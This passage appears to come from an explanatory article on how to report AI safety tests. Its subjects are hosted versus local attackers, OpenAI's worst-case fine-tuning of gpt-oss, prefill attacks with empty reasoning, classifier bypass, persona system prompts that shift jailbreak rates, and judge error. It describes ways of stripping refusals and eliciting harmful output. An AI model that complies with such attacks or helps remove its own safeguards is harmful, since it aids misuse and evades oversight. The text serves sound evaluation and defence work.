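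The solution is to score the trace and the answer separately and publish both rates. Separate rates also help businesses that run an open-weight model themselves, since they can choose what to display. OpenAI advises developers not to show users the raw reasoning of the gpt-oss models without filtering or summarising it, because it can contain material that breaks the company's safety policies. If the kitchen shop follows this advice, its visitors see only the final answers, even though anyone who downloads the same weights can read the traces.

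Hiding the reasoning trace doesn't help when the harmful material is in the answer, as it was for gpt-oss-120b when the researchers left the reasoning empty.

### Testing a model and testing a system

A model test measures how the trained weights respond, while a system test measures the whole service, including its system prompt, filters and usage limits. Two services can get the same result in a system test for different reasons. For example, one might run a model that complies with 3% of harmful requests and have no filter, while the other runs a model that complies with 30%, behind a filter that blocks nine in ten of the harmful answers. Both services then give harmful answers to 3% of harmful requests. If both companies release their weights, people who download the second model get it without the filter, so it complies with 30% of their harmful requests.

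Even the 3% for the filtered service is correct only if the filter works equally well on every attack. Nasr and colleagues developed attacks that got past the model and its detector together, so a tester should attack the complete system instead of multiplying separate results for the model and the filter.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of classifiers that protect a model in production, gave human attackers API access to the defended model and asked for a single method that would work on every target question. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards, so replies that complied but contained little useful information did not count. The result applies only while the classifiers are running and doesn't show how the model would respond if someone ran its weights without them.

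The MLCommons method works on both models and systems. Maple and colleagues expect complete systems with safeguards to do better than models alone, but they left closed commercial services for later versions because they wanted to control who kept their test prompts and because some providers' terms may prohibit adversarial testing.

A system prompt can change an attack's success rate even if nobody wrote it with safety in mind. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with system prompts describing a personality, such as a conscientious one, and left the attacks unchanged. One attack's success rate on a Llama 2 model rose from 2% to 58%, while another's on a Llama 3.1 model fell from 54% to 2%. For 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities gave a higher success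 rate than the default.

Taking the highest of five results makes an increase more likely, and the models were small and mostly old, but a change of 56 points is still too large to ignore. The shop's instruction to be polite and discuss only products and deliveries could make an attack more or less effective, so a test of the model without that instruction may not predict how the shop's assistant will behave.

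### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published tests of gpt-oss that covered two kinds of attacker. It tried known jailbreaks on the released model to simulate an attacker who can only write prompts. About 98–99% of gpt-oss-120b's replies contained no unsafe content, depending on the category. OpenAI also trained its own harmful versions of the model and measured what they could do, since an attacker who has the weights could do the same training.

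For the second test, reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss-120b but couldn't build a similar model from scratch.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and expert data, and another on cybersecurity, with 264 practice challenges in which the model had to break into a program or decode a message.

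The model retrained for biology improved a good deal, partly because it had stopped refusing. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the retrained model scored above the human expert baseline. Measuring only refusals would not have revealed this ability. On OpenAI's four biology benchmarks, the retrained model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

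The cybersecurity training made little difference. The retrained model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where it had to carry out an attack from start to finish, it never succeeded without hints. The original model had not refused any of the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached the company's "High" level of risk. For biology, that level means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The researchers also concluded that the release would add little to what other open-weight models could already do. This comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to the other models, because the researchers didn't retrain those models.

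The test may still have underestimated the worst case. The training data was limited, the tools were simple, and the researchers didn't try extensive further training on the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. The test also used 2025 methods, and later ones may get more out of the same weights. OpenAI designed the test and judged the result, although three outside reviewers examined the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

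The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be practical for an attacker using a private machine to search public code for weaknesses. But hundreds of failed attempts on someone else's live network would probably attract attention.

"Weight holder" can mean anyone from the well-funded team assumed in this test to a person running one command in a free abliteration tool. A report on an open-weight model should therefore state which changes the attacker made and how much they cost.

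### A short access statement

The eight-part statement below combines the distinctions that matter in these studies and is not an existing standard. The nearest published framework, by Charnock and colleagues, has three levels that combine access to the model, information about it and time for testing. It describes what a company gives an outside evaluator, which can differ from what an attacker would have. For example, a tester may use the weights to find an attack and then check whether an ordinary app user could carry it out. The statement should describe the attacker the test is meant to represent.

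The table shows it filled in for the two tests of gpt-oss-120b, the hosted MLCommons benchmark and the local prefill test with empty reasoning.

| Part of the statement | Hosted test | Local test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | App user | Weight holder |
| Writable parts of the context | One user message | Everything; the test used the user message, an empty reasoning part and the start of the answer |
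| Template and token access | None assumed | Full, including special tokens |
| Visible outputs | The response; the threat model doesn't mention reasoning traces | Reasoning and answer |
| Sampling control | None; the testers fixed the settings | Full, but the test used the defaults |
| Permitted model changes | None | Any, but the test made none |
| Active safeguards | Trained refusals and any filters run by the host | Trained refusals only |
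| Attempts and adaptation | One exchange per prompt, using known attacks, with no changes after a failure | 115 prefilled tries per request, using 23 general strategies, with no changes after a failure |

The local column separates what the attacker could do from what the testers did. Without that distinction, a reader might take the result as the most that someone with the weights could achieve. The testers didn't retrain the model or adjust their openings after a refusal, but a real attacker with the weights could do both.

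Some conclusions carry over from one setting to the other. If A is the set of things an attacker can do in the hosted test and B is the larger set available locally, then

best possible success with A ≤ best possible success with B

Any message that obtains an unsafe response through Together AI should also work for someone with the weights, who can copy the same template, system prompt and settings. A weight holder might also succeed where the hosted attacks failed, by prefilling the response or retraining the model, so those failures don't show that the model resists attackers who have the weights.

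Evidence of a limit carries over in the opposite direction, from weight holders to visitors. If the most capable version a weight holder can train can't break into a simulated network, a visitor using the ordinary model probably can't get it to do so either. This holds only if the hosted service doesn't add anything the local test lacked, such as better tools. The local test must also be thorough, since a weak attempt to retrain a model proves little about its limits.

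The success rate from the local test doesn't apply to a host that builds the whole reply. It could apply to a host that lets customers leave the reasoning empty and write the start of the answer, if its filters don't block the result and customers can make enough attempts. A tester could check this by sending the same prefilled requests through that host.

The gap between the two tests' results doesn't measure how much danger the extra access adds. The benchmark used 264 requests on 11 subjects, including defamation and privacy, while the prefill study used 179 requests that mostly concerned weapons. The benchmark's figure is an average increase over plain requests, while the prefill study counted a request as a success if any of 115 tries worked. Models may also behave differently when they notice a prefill.

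Errors by the judges add to the uncertainty. Suppose the true share of harmful responses is α. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the share a judge reports will, on average, be

(share of harmful responses it catches) × α + (share of safe responses it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Two equally safe models can therefore get different scores if the judge makes more mistakes on one of them. In their example, both models give harmful responses half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet it labels 46% of one model's responses as harmful and 60% of the other's.

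When Maple and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, the formula gives a reported share of at least 37.9%, even for a perfectly safe model. But the average reported in the benchmark was only 18.65% under attack. The judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark, perhaps because more of them were clear refusals. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the 3.3 points for gpt-oss-120b. Three of the other models appeared safer under attack than without it, which could reflect real resistance, confusion about the disguised requests or mistakes by the judge.

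To measure what access adds, a tester would have to keep the requests, the judge and the number of tries the same and change one part of the access statement at a time. Struppek and colleagues did some of this by comparing openings placed in the reasoning trace with openings placed in the answer after empty reasoning. The next step would be to run the same conditions on a hosted copy with its filters on.

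The kitchen shop can't learn from either test whether its assistant would honour a forged discount, because neither attacker wrote an earlier turn and neither set of requests included discounts. A test of this would need the shop's real system prompt, any checks the shop runs before it issues a code, and an app user who can edit the conversation stored in the browser.
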